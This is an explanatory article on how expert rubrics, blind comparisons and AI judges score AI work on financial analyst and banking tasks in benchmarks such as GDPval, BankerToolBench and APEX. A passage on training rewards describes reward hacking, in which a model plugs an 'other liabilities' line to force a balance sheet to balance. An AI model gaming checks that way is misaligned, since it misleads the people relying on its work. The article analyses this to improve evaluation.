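# Expert-rubric benchmarks of AI on financial analyst and investment-banking work

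## How expert grading turns a piece of financial work into a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed method for marking the results. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have built benchmarks from the everyday work of financial analysts and junior investment bankers. A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) receives a request that a senior colleague might send, and can use spreadsheets, company filings and code to complete it. In some benchmarks, people who have done the job compare the model's work directly with a professional's. In others, they write down in advance what good work must contain, and a second AI system checks the model's work against those requirements.

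The same spreadsheet can earn 90 points out of 100 or none depending on the marking rule, as a worked example below shows.

### What analysts and junior bankers hand in

Investment banks advise companies that want to buy a competitor, sell themselves or raise money. Junior bankers do the calculations and prepare the documents, and analysts at investment firms do much of the same work for investors. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) surveyed bankers about what juniors spend their time on and how valuable that work is, then chose 100 tasks to match. The tasks include 18 discounted cash flow models, 15 buyout and credit models, 10 tables of comparable companies and 8 pitchbooks. The average task took bankers five hours, and the longest took 21. The finished workbook, slide deck or memo that a task requires is its *deliverable*.

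A discounted cash flow analysis (DCF) values a company from the cash it should generate in future. The analyst rebuilds the company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement from past reports and projects all three several years ahead. The projection yields free cash flow for each year: operating profit after tax, plus depreciation and amortisation, minus capital spending and any increase in working capital. The value of the whole business is then

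$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{FCF_t}{(1+WACC)^t} + \frac{1}{(1+WACC)^N}\cdot\frac{FCF_{N+1}}{WACC-g}$$

WACC is the weighted average cost of capital, the blended return that lenders and shareholders require, and *g* is the growth rate after the last forecast year *N*. The second term, the terminal value, covers everything beyond the forecast. Subtracting net debt gives the value belonging to shareholders. Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the result. If next year's cash flow is $100 million and grows 2% a year forever, the business is worth about $1,667 million at a WACC of 8% and $1,429 million at 9%.

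A leveraged buyout (LBO) is the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. An LBO model sets out the price and the loans, calculates how fast the company's cash can repay them, and computes the buyer's return when it sells the company some years later. A comparable-company table is a simpler way to value a company. It lists similar public companies with their ratios of value to earnings and applies a typical ratio to the company being valued, so the valuation depends heavily on which companies the analyst includes. A pitchbook, or pitch deck, is the slide presentation in which a bank proposes a deal to a client, and its figures have to match the workbook they come from.

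Filing research is a smaller unit of work, in which an analyst answers questions from the reports that listed US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) collected 537 such questions from finance professionals for *Finance Agent Benchmark*. An easy one asks for Salesforce's revenue in a single quarter. A hard one asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Experts took about 17 minutes per question.

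### Why matching one answer is not enough

Older tests of financial ability asked for a single short answer. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about pages from the earnings reports of large US companies. Each question came with the calculation that answers it, and 59% of the calculations had one step.

Chen and colleagues marked answers in two ways. Execution accuracy checks only the final number, and *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023) describes it as effectively a count of exact matches. Program accuracy replaces the numbers in a calculation with symbols and checks whether the steps are mathematically equivalent to the expert's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that execution accuracy can credit a model that reaches the right number by luck, and that program accuracy can reject a sound calculation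 that takes a different route. Two outside professionals who answered 200 of the questions averaged 91% execution accuracy and 87% program accuracy. Some later studies also accept near matches. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026), for instance, reports FinQA results both for strict numeric equality and for answers within a small tolerance.

FinanceBench, a set of 10,231 questions about 40 listed US companies, had already moved partly away from exact matching. A typical question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022, and the expert's answer is $63,078 million. This is a *reference answer*, an answer or workbook that an expert produced and graders use as the standard for marking others. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023), in *FinanceBench*, read 2,400 model responses by hand. They accepted small rounding errors, a switch from millions to billions, and answers that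 differed from the expert's but were still valid. Some questions have no single answer. Whether a company is capital-intensive, for example, depends on the evidence one picks.

Current studies don't all grade FinanceBench answers the same way. *RIT-RAG* (2026) uses a language model instructed to ignore immaterial rounding and accept reasonable interpretations, while *Mint-Agent* (2026) reports using the benchmark's official answer-matching procedure. FinanceBench scores from the same year may therefore not be comparable.

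A full deliverable is much harder to mark this way. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled valuation workbooks by practising analysts, each with roughly 2,000 to 35,000 cells. A grader who compared only the final share price would learn almost nothing about such a file. The senior banker who receives it wants to trace figures back to their sources. She also wants to change an assumption and see the valuation move, which works only if the forecast cells hold live formulas. The share price has no single correct value, because competent analysts who model the same company often reach quite different ones. Other parts of the workbook do have exact answers, because past revenue must match the filings and total assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Marking has to handle both kinds of content.

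### Rubrics, judges and agreement

Most of the newer benchmarks score work with a *rubric*, a written list of checkable statements, or *criteria*, for marking one task's deliverable. In one BankerToolBench rubric, a criterion requires first-year earnings per share after a merger to be within five cents of $2.70. Another requires a working sensitivity table, which shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each BankerToolBench criterion is marked pass or fail and has a weight: 1 for something nice to have, 3 for a minor point, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. The benchmark's rubrics have an average of 150 criteria.

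Benchmarks differ in how their rubrics are written. The bankers behind BankerToolBench did each task themselves, compared their work with an AI attempt, and then wrote the criteria, partly from templates and AI-written drafts. For the Finance Agent questions, Bigeard and colleagues had a language model extract the key points from the expert's answer, then checked each list by hand. The second method is cheaper, but anything the expert left out of the answer will also be missing from the rubric.

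Paying bankers to check 150 criteria on every deliverable from every model is expensive, so benchmark builders mostly rely on an *AI judge* (also called an LLM judge, grader or verifier), which is a language model or agent that marks work against a rubric or compares two pieces of work. The judge needs access to the original file. Lau and colleagues point out that converting a spreadsheet to plain text replaces its formulas with values, so neither a person nor a machine can tell a calculated forecast from a typed-in number. Their judge opens the workbook and runs code on it.

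The usual check on a judge is *inter-rater agreement*, or how often two graders reach the same verdict on the same work. Raw agreement flatters graders when most verdicts go the same way. If two graders each pass 80% of criteria at random, they will still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. If those two graders in fact agree on 90% of criteria, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

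In BankerToolBench, the AI judge matched bankers' verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.76, while bankers matched one another on 84.6%. By this measure, the judge applies a rubric about as reliably as a banker does. Agreement figures cannot show whether the rubric lists the right criteria. Before Lau and colleagues set any rubrics, they asked bankers to criticise deliverables freely, and different bankers picked out very different flaws in the same file. A finished rubric removes most of that disagreement by telling graders what to check. Two graders can therefore agree on every criterion and still both miss a flaw that would have stopped a third banker from sending the file.

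### Four ways to arrive at a number

The first design, *blind comparison*, needs no rubric. Graders see a model's deliverable and a professional's for the same task, without being told which is which, and say which is better. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark spanning many occupations, uses this method with professionals as graders, though writing style can reveal which deliverable is the model's. The result is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work. This rate depends on how ties are counted. A model that wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50 has a win rate of 30%, or 50% if ties count as wins.

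Blind comparison lets graders react to anything in the file, including faults that nobody would have thought to list, but it is slow and needs experts each time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces the experts with an AI judge on GDPval's tasks. In a check on one model's work, the judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%), though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

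*Partial credit* scores a deliverable by the share of criteria it passes, usually with weights. In the formula that BankerToolBench uses,

$$\text{Score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i*, and $p_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This rule can distinguish a poor attempt from a slightly less poor one, but it lets strengths offset faults, which they often don't in a real bank. Lau and colleagues warn that a deliverable can score above 95 and still not be *client-ready*, meaning good enough to send to a senior banker or client without further changes.

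*All-or-nothing scoring* gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Bigeard and colleagues use it for filing questions and add a criterion that fails any answer that contradicts the expert's. This is sensible for short answers, because an analyst who gets two of three revenue figures right has not answered the question. It works less well for long rubrics. A model with an independent 99% chance of passing each criterion would get full marks on 97% of tasks with three criteria, but on only 22% of tasks with 150.

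A *validity gate* is a compromise between these two rules. The grader computes partial credit as usual, but a disqualifying fault puts a ceiling on the result. If several gates apply, the lowest ceiling counts:

$$\text{Final score} = \min(\text{partial credit},\ \text{lowest ceiling triggered})$$

Lu and colleagues use such gates in their benchmark, GAUGE, for faults that make a financial model unusable no matter how good the rest is.

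The scoring rule can greatly change how far apart two models appear. On *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of 928 financial research questions, the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earn a rubric score of 58.8%, pass 65.3% of the criteria, and contain a correct final answer 44.3% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini gets 22.3%, 30.4% and 6.6% on the same measures. GPT-5.5's result is a little over twice as high by criteria passed and nearly seven times as high by correct final answers.

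### An invented workbook under each rule

The following example is invented. A model has built a DCF workbook, and a rubric of ten criteria applies to it.

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs have clear names | 3 | Pass |
| Inputs and formulas have different colours | 3 | Pass |
| Units are the same throughout | 3 | Pass |
| Historical figures carry a source | 3 | Pass |
| Past revenue matches the filings | 5 | Pass |
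| Forecast cells contain formulas | 5 | Pass |
| Free cash flow leaves out interest | 5 | Pass |
| Long-run growth is below WACC | 5 | Pass |
| Share value is net of debt | 5 | Pass |
| The balance sheet balances in every forecast year | 10 | Fail |

The last line is serious because assets equal liabilities plus equity by definition. A gap means the model contains an error, and the reader does not know where it is or whether it affects the valuation.

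A workbook that passes nine of ten criteria scores 90% without weights. With weights, it earns 37 of 47 points, or about 79%. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 0. If a gate caps the score at 40 for an unbalanced balance sheet, the workbook gets 40.

Now take a second workbook that balances and fails only on its tab names.

| Marking rule | First workbook (does not balance) | Second workbook (unclear tab names) |
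|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, unweighted | 90 | 90 |
| Partial credit, weighted | 79 | 94 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted partial credit with a gate at 40 | 40 | 94 |

A banker would send the first workbook back but could use the second after a minute's work. Two of the four scoring rules give the workbooks identical scores. Their scores differ by 15 points under the rule that uses weights and by 54 under the rule that uses a gate.

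A blind comparison doesn't give either file a fixed score, because the result depends on what the human handed in. The first workbook should lose to a tidy professional model that balances. But if the professional ran out of time and typed the forecasts in by hand, a grader might well prefer the AI's version, even though its balance sheet doesn't balance. Without a rubric line that points to the gap, the grader might not even notice it.

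### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a number called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. A rubric score can serve as the reward, and Lau and colleagues used theirs as the only reward when they trained two open models on banking tasks. The scoring rule has to distinguish between attempts by the same model, because a batch of equal rewards doesn't indicate how to adjust the parameters. All-or-nothing scoring tends to fail with weak models because they get 0 every time, whereas partial credit still gives an attempt that passes 40 criteria a higher reward than one that passes 30.

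A measure can rank models well and still make a poor reward. When Lu and colleagues removed the gates from GAUGE, only 11 of the 276 pairs among their 24 models changed order. A score that gives broken workbooks ample credit thus produced nearly the same ranking, presumably because models that avoid structural faults also tend to do better elsewhere. Training can break that link because it is a long search for anything that raises the score, including whatever the rubric's writers failed to rule out. Raising the reward without improving the work is called *reward hacking*. In the invented workbook, the model could fix the error behind the unbalanced balance sheet, or it could add a line called "other liabilities" that absorbs the difference each year, which accountants call a plug. Either change passes the tenth criterion, but the plug takes only one formula. The plug is worth 21 points under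 weighted partial credit, 60 under the gate and 100 under all-or-nothing scoring, so the stricter rules reward it more unless some other criterion catches it.

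## GDPval's blind comparisons with professionals' own work

OpenAI's *GDPval* relies on blind comparisons by graders who work in the occupation that each task comes from. A rubric line that checks only whether the balance sheet balances will pass a workbook that uses a plug to force the balance, but a professional may spot the odd "other liabilities" line and prefer someone else's version.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, as an open "gold subset", and the benchmark's headline results come from that subset.

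### Where finance fits in

OpenAI started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is at least 60% digital. In finance and insurance, these were financial managers (about $148 billion a year in total pay), customer service representatives ($124 billion), securities and financial services sales agents ($52 billion), personal financial advisors ($43 billion), and financial and investment analysts ($40 billion).

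GDPval does not treat investment banking as a separate occupation, but it seems to include some investment-banking work. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* describes a prompt for investment bankers to produce a competitor landscape of last-mile delivery (carrying parcels to customers' doors). A junior banker could put a page like that in a pitchbook.

Only five of the 220 open tasks cover financial and investment analysts, the occupation closest to the modelling and research described earlier. An average for the whole finance sector gives customer service as much weight as these analysts' work.

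### From a work request to a test task

Task writers needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14. Roughly one applicant in ten passed the screening, and the writers' former employers include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Each writer used work from their own career to create a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable. Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided. The median task in the gold subset takes a professional five hours.

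EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, reproduces part of one open *GDPval* task that is close to financial work, although OpenAI classifies it under accountants and auditors in the professional services sector. An auditor receives a workbook called "Population", which lists a company's reported measures of financial-crime risk, and has to test whether the figures are accurate. Because checking every row would take too long, the auditor calculates how many rows to test, picks a sample that covers all divisions and sub-divisions, and marks the chosen rows in column K. The deliverable is a new workbook, "Sample", with the selected rows on one tab and the sample-size calculation on another.

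Even the sample size depends on judgement. A common formula is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where *z* reflects the confidence level, *p* is the error rate the auditor expects and *e* is the margin of error. Take 90% confidence (*z* ≈ 1.645) and a margin of 10 percentage points as an illustration. An auditor who assumes nothing about the error rate sets *p* at 50% and tests 68 rows. One who has reason to expect errors in about 10% of rows tests 25. Both can defend their choice, and their workbooks will have few rows in common. A human grader can accept either, while a rubric has to anticipate both.

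This task does have a rubric, which gives two points for a workbook with the right name, two for a tab called "Sample Size Calculation" and one for naming the first tab "Sample". Another criterion looks for a flag or note on extreme changes, such as those of 100% or more. The last item is worth five points, as much as the three naming criteria combined. It reads, in full, "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable", which gives a grader no standard to apply.

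The headline win rates do not use the rubrics, which OpenAI created mainly for an AI judge, discussed below. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), says the task writers wrote them. But the later conference version of *GDPval* credits experts trained in rubric writing, and says a second expert from the task writer's occupation reviewed the rubrics. A model then suggested refinements, and a rubric writer checked every revision.

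At launch, OpenAI released the prompts and reference files. According to EvalScope's documentation, the rubrics and the professionals' own deliverables have since become public, and OpenAI no longer accepts files for grading. Outsiders who want a score must now hire experts or set up a judge themselves.

In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval's finance rubrics for being created separately, so that nothing carries over from one analyst task to the next. They propose extracting an occupation's standards from real documents its members have produced, then reusing those standards across tasks.

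### The 2025 results, and how little they say about finance

OpenAI tested seven models in 2025. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared every attempt with the professional's deliverable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5 reached 39.0%, and GPT-4o, released a year earlier, reached 12.5%. *GDPval* defines the GPT-5 and GPT-4o figures as outright wins, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reports 12.4% for GPT-4o's wins and ties together, so both figures probably include ties.

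OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a code tool, but used the rival companies' consumer apps for Claude, Gemini and Grok because those handled files better. A win rate therefore measures a model together with its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns.

Results varied widely by occupation and file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 81% of comparisons on tasks for counter and rental clerks and 2% on those for audio and video technicians, according to Gizmodo, which lists financial managers among the occupations where models struggled. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude win rates, probably including ties, of 45% on Excel files, 48% on PowerPoint files and 14% on plain text. Spreadsheets and slides were among its better formats, but these averages cover all occupations, whose spreadsheets range from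 nurse managers' rotas to discounted cash flow models.

With five tasks per occupation, the result for financial managers is weak evidence in any case. Each model had 45 comparisons there, but they are not 45 independent trials. A model that misreads a prompt once will probably misread it again, and all three experts will then mark it down. The standard error of a win rate *p* is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

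with *n* comparisons in total, *m* comparisons per task (here nine), and *ρ* for how closely the verdicts on one task go together, from 0 to 1. The table assumes a *ρ* of 0.5, purely for illustration, and a model that is truly level with the professionals.

| Group | Tasks | Comparisons | Where the measured rate would usually fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation | 5 | 45 | 17% to 83% |
| All of finance and insurance | 25 | 225 | 35% to 65% |
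| Whole gold subset | 220 | 1,980 | 45% to 55% |

Claude's 47.6% is therefore compatible with being level with the professionals overall. For a single occupation, any score from 25% to 75% is compatible with being level. More graders would not help much, because there are too few tasks. The full set has about 30 tasks per occupation, which under the same assumption would narrow the range to 37–63%.

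FinProBench covers only finance but is no larger. Wang and colleagues had a panel of AI judges score human and AI deliverables on 20 tasks, each from a different financial role. The human work averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the three AI systems averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6, with overlapping margins of error. The rubrics came from documents professionals had written, so they may also favour work that follows professional habits. Neither benchmark can establish whether the models matched finance professionals.

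### Why experts turned model work down

Graders had to give written reasons, and OpenAI used a model to sort them into categories. *GDPval* labels the resulting figures as percentages of all samples. Added up across the four models in the analysis, however, they come to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of one pool of failures. Recalculated for each model separately, they look like this:

| Model | Did not follow instructions | Formatting faults | Factual errors |
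|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 18% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 65% | 26% | 9% |

Missing content was the most common fault, at about a quarter of the pool. Gemini and Grok often failed to produce a requested file.

Experts reported only the faults they noticed and chose to mention, so their comments don't show that the numbers in the files were mostly right. They spent an average of 109 minutes on a first look at a task that took a professional about 400 minutes to do. That is long enough to notice a missing tab or a chart that runs off the page, but it may not be long enough to trace the formulas through a large workbook. An expert who has already found a missing tab also has little reason to trace them.

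Appearance clearly affects graders' verdicts. OpenAI wrote a general prompt, with nothing about finance or any other occupation, that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any problems. It also had the model make four attempts and used a GPT-5 judge to pick the best. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate with expert graders rose by five percentage points. Clients care whether a slide is legible, so this is a real improvement, but a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean better analysis.

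OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and reports that it did. The announcement doesn't give the size of the gain or the reward used, so it is unclear whether the extra training improved the substance of the work, its presentation or both.

OpenAI took a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts to rate how bad its deliverable was. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, roughly 3% of the total, were for work that would do harm if somebody used it, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work.

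GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the re-rated sample was typical, around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29) and nearly 2% were catastrophic. The true figures could be higher, because nobody rated the deliverables that won. These rates cover all 44 occupations, with no separate rate for finance. A hidden error in a valuation's discount rate could cost a client more than most of OpenAI's examples of a catastrophe, though it resembles none of them.

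### What a win leaves open

A win means only that graders preferred the AI's file to the professional's, and nobody certifies that either file is correct. The task reviews give some assurance about the professional's deliverable, but *GDPval* acknowledges that this deliverable might be unsatisfactory.

A file that loses can still be useful, as the "acceptable but subpar" ratings show. The opponent was an experienced professional who had written the task, while a bank would normally give much of this work to someone in their first or second year. A model that loses to a person with 14 years' experience might still match the junior it would assist. GDPval does not compare models with juniors, and its graders were not asked whether a file was client-ready, as BankerToolBench's graders were.

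The distinction matters for OpenAI's estimates of savings. Counting only the time a model needs to respond, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals. In practice someone has to check the result. OpenAI therefore also calculated the expected time if an expert tries the model once, reviews the output and redoes the task whenever the output falls short:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

The expected time per task is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time a professional needs and *w* is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, this is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. The speed-up is 90 times when only the model's time is counted, but 1.12 times when review and the professional's own work are included. With GPT-4o, the expert would lose time overall.

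Using the win rate for *w* assumes that the expert accepts every file at least as good as their own would have been and redoes the rest. A banker would decide differently, because she could accept a slightly worse file if it is correct but would have to reject a better one with a wrong share count. OpenAI points out that the calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that slip through. In a deal, that cost could easily exceed the value of the 44 minutes saved.

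### Complete instructions and a single attempt

GDPval prompts specify what to produce, which files to use and often the layout. Graders considered 89% of the gold-subset prompts well specified, meaning as clear and detailed as real instructions usually are. But the model receives everything in one message and submits its work once, so it cannot check which of two revenue figures the client prefers or revise its work after a senior colleague's comments. OpenAI also left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people, and much of a banker's work depends on at least one of these.

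To test how much the detail in the prompts helps, OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where in the reference files to find the data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders judged GPT-5's work worse on the short prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the context. OpenAI ran this test on an earlier version of the gold subset, so the size of the drop can't be applied to the published win rates. But the result suggests that those win rates overstate how well the same model would do with a two-line email from a managing director.

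Later benchmarks have moved towards prompts as short as a two-line email. *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the model a brief request and many files, and requires its work to meet every point of a rubric.

### The automated grader

Each expert comparison takes more than an hour, so OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 as an AI judge. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and the rubric, and picks the better deliverable. To measure its agreement with experts, OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 for a model win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so it is 0.5 when one verdict is a tie and the other is a win.

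On this scale, the judge agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Both figures are closer to chance than they seem. Suppose two graders each favour a model in 35% of comparisons and never call a tie. They would agree 54.5% of the time by chance (0.35² + 0.65²). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be about 0.36 between experts and 0.25 between the judge and an expert. BankerToolBench's judge reached a kappa of 0.76 with bankers, but on the much narrower question of whether a file meets one written criterion. *GDPval* does not report kappa, on the grounds that it is less suited to ordered scores like these.

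Chance may also help explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work nearly every grader rejects. Agreement was lowest for strong models whose work is close to the professional's, which is where a buyer of these systems would most like to rely on the judge.

OpenAI also reports that the judge has no internet access, can run only Python, handles audio poorly and sometimes renders fonts differently from an office computer. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons. For finance, the more serious problem is that the judge agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. That fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own output, and it makes the judge poorly suited to comparing OpenAI's models with competitors' models. OpenAI still recommends comparison by experts.

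### Later scores and GDPval-AA

The 2025 results are out of date. The *GDPval* poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that several models scored above 50% in updated expert comparisons, with the best at roughly 74% wins plus ties. LLM Reference, a website that collects model scores, lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on *GDPval*, taken from OpenAI's April 2026 launch materials. The entry does not identify the evaluator or separate wins from ties.

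The poster's 74% counts ties as wins, so the share of outright wins could be much lower. The public leaderboard has separate columns for wins and for wins plus ties, according to the benchmark page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Models have improved a great deal since Claude Opus 4.1 by either measure. The new totals still average over 44 occupations, most of them unrelated to finance, and have the same limits on what a win shows. A model can win most comparisons and still make a damaging error in a few per cent of its files.

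Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a separate measure called GDPval-AA. It uses an AI judge in place of the experts and reports ratings in the style of Elo, the system that ranks chess players. In a standard Elo system, the expected score of model A against model B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means that A should take about 76% of the points in comparisons with B, with ties worth half. Adding the same amount to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other entrants. A high GDPval-AA rating therefore shows that an AI judge prefers one model's files to those of other models. It cannot be converted into a win rate against professionals unless the professionals' files have a rating on the same scale.

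## Mercor's APEX checklists for banking tasks

A checklist gives each answer its own score, unlike a GDPval-AA rating. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, has built two benchmarks that use checklists to grade answers to banking tasks. In APEX-v1, a model reads a request and a few documents and writes one reply. In APEX-Agents, it works through the files, emails and spreadsheets of a simulated office. Both report a percentage for investment banking, but the percentages are not directly comparable, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*.

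### How the text benchmark's rubrics came about

The first version of APEX, short for AI Productivity Index, appeared in September 2025 with 200 cases, split equally among investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary medical care. Later that year, *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) introduced APEX-v1-extended, which has 400 cases, 100 of them in banking. All 400 are *held-out tasks*, which Mercor keeps out of developers' training data so that a score measures more than memorisation. Mercor (2025) released 100 more cases from the same production process for anyone to train on.

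Applicants to write cases had an interview and then a paid test of one to two hours in writing prompts and rubrics. The 137 contributors to the extended version had at least seven years' experience on average, and Mercor lists Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Evercore among the bankers' firms. Each writer based a request on their own daily work and found or created the source documents. A reviewer had to approve the request before the writer could draft the rubric, and a reviewer then checked the rubric. The average case across the four jobs would take a professional an estimated 2.7 hours.

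A banking rubric has about 12 criteria, and they all count equally. One of the open cases shows what they look like. The investment firm TPG is thinking of buying a European distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives an LBO workbook and has to raise payroll growth from 5% to 7% a year. It then works out what happens if TPG sells the company in 2028 for 15 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), or in 2029 for 16 times. Each sale has five criteria:

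| What the criterion checks | Sale in 2028 (accepted range) | Sale in 2029 (accepted range) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' annual return, after the fund manager's share | 29.79% (29.49–30.09%) | 27.36% (27.09–27.63%) |
| Investors' proceeds as a multiple of the money they put in | 2.84 (2.81–2.87) | 3.35 (3.32–3.39) |
| Fund manager's share of the profit, known as carry | $16.67m ($16.51m–$16.84m) | $21.23m ($21.02m–$21.44m) |
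| Part of the gain due to EBITDA growth | 17.64% (17.46–17.81%) | 18.54% (18.35–18.72%) |
| Part of the gain due to selling at a higher multiple | 73.88% (73.14–74.62%) | 70.81% (70.10–71.52%) |

The ranges allow an error of about 1% either way, enough for differences in rounding. No criterion covers how the model reached its figures.

The ten criteria also overlap heavily. An annual return *r* over *n* years turns each dollar into $(1+r)^n$ dollars, so the first two rows contain nearly the same information (1.2979⁴ is 2.84, and 1.2736⁵ is 3.35). A model that gets one right will almost always get the other right.

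A single mistake can make a model fail all ten criteria. Under the prompt's terms, investors first recover their money plus 8% a year. Company managers then receive 5% of the remaining profit through share options, and the fund manager's carry is 20% of what is left. The carry is therefore 19% of the remaining profit (0.95 × 0.20), which implies a remaining profit of $87.7 million for the 2028 sale. If a model forgets the managers' 5% but does everything else correctly, it gets a carry of $17.5 million and an investors' multiple of about 2.92, both outside the accepted ranges. Its annual return is also too high, and the two percentages in the last rows are too low because the prompt defines the gain net of the options. The same happens for 2029, so the model scores 0%.

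In another of Mercor's sample cases, a similar slip costs much less. The model has to calculate the WACC of Coupang, an online retailer, from share prices, Treasury yields and a company filing:

$$WACC = \frac{E}{D+E}\,\bigl(r_f + \beta \cdot \text{ERP}\bigr) + \frac{D}{D+E}\,r_d\,(1-t)$$

*E* and *D* are the values of the company's equity and debt, $r_f$ is the risk-free interest rate, and ERP is the extra return that investors expect from shares. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share price moves with the market, $r_d$ is the cost of debt and *t* is the tax rate. The rubric has one criterion for each of ten outputs. A wrong beta also makes the cost of equity and the final WACC wrong, so the answer fails three criteria. The other seven don't depend on beta, so the answer still scores 70% even though the WACC, which is the number the banker needs, is wrong.

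One mistake lowers the score by 100 points in the first case and 30 in the second. The difference comes from how the rubric writer divided up the answer and has little to do with how serious the mistake is. Averaging over 100 cases smooths this out for ranking models, but a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the work is usable.

### Marking and scores on the text benchmark

The extended version also changed the marking. In the original, a panel of language models marked the cases, and each model under test received the median score from three answers. Bencheck and colleagues replaced the panel with a single AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the mean score from eight answers. They also cut the average rubric across all jobs from 29 criteria to 15, partly by removing excess criteria from old cases. A model's score may therefore differ between the two versions because of these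 changes alone.

The judge reads the answer and marks one criterion at a time as pass or fail. Bencheck and colleagues say that using a single judge is fast and transparent and maintains quality, but they do not report how often it agrees with people. Agreement is probably high on criteria that are simple for a language model to check, such as whether a reply gives a return between 29.49% and 30.09%, but this is a guess without published numbers.

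The main metric is the *mean score*, the average share of criteria that a model's answers meet. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mean score in banking, 63.0%, followed by GPT-5 at 61.3%. Banking was the hardest of the four jobs. By comparison, the best score in law was 77.9%. GPT-5.1 scored only 44.3% in banking, 17 points below GPT-5. Mercor said GPT-5.1 did poorly across the benchmark because OpenAI had designed it mainly to be more conversational.

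By September 2026, the best banking score had risen to 73.2%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 21 November 2026, *The AI Productivity Index* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first at 83.6%, five points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Banking's top score is now higher than those for law and medicine, so banking no longer comes last.

### Banking tasks in a simulated office

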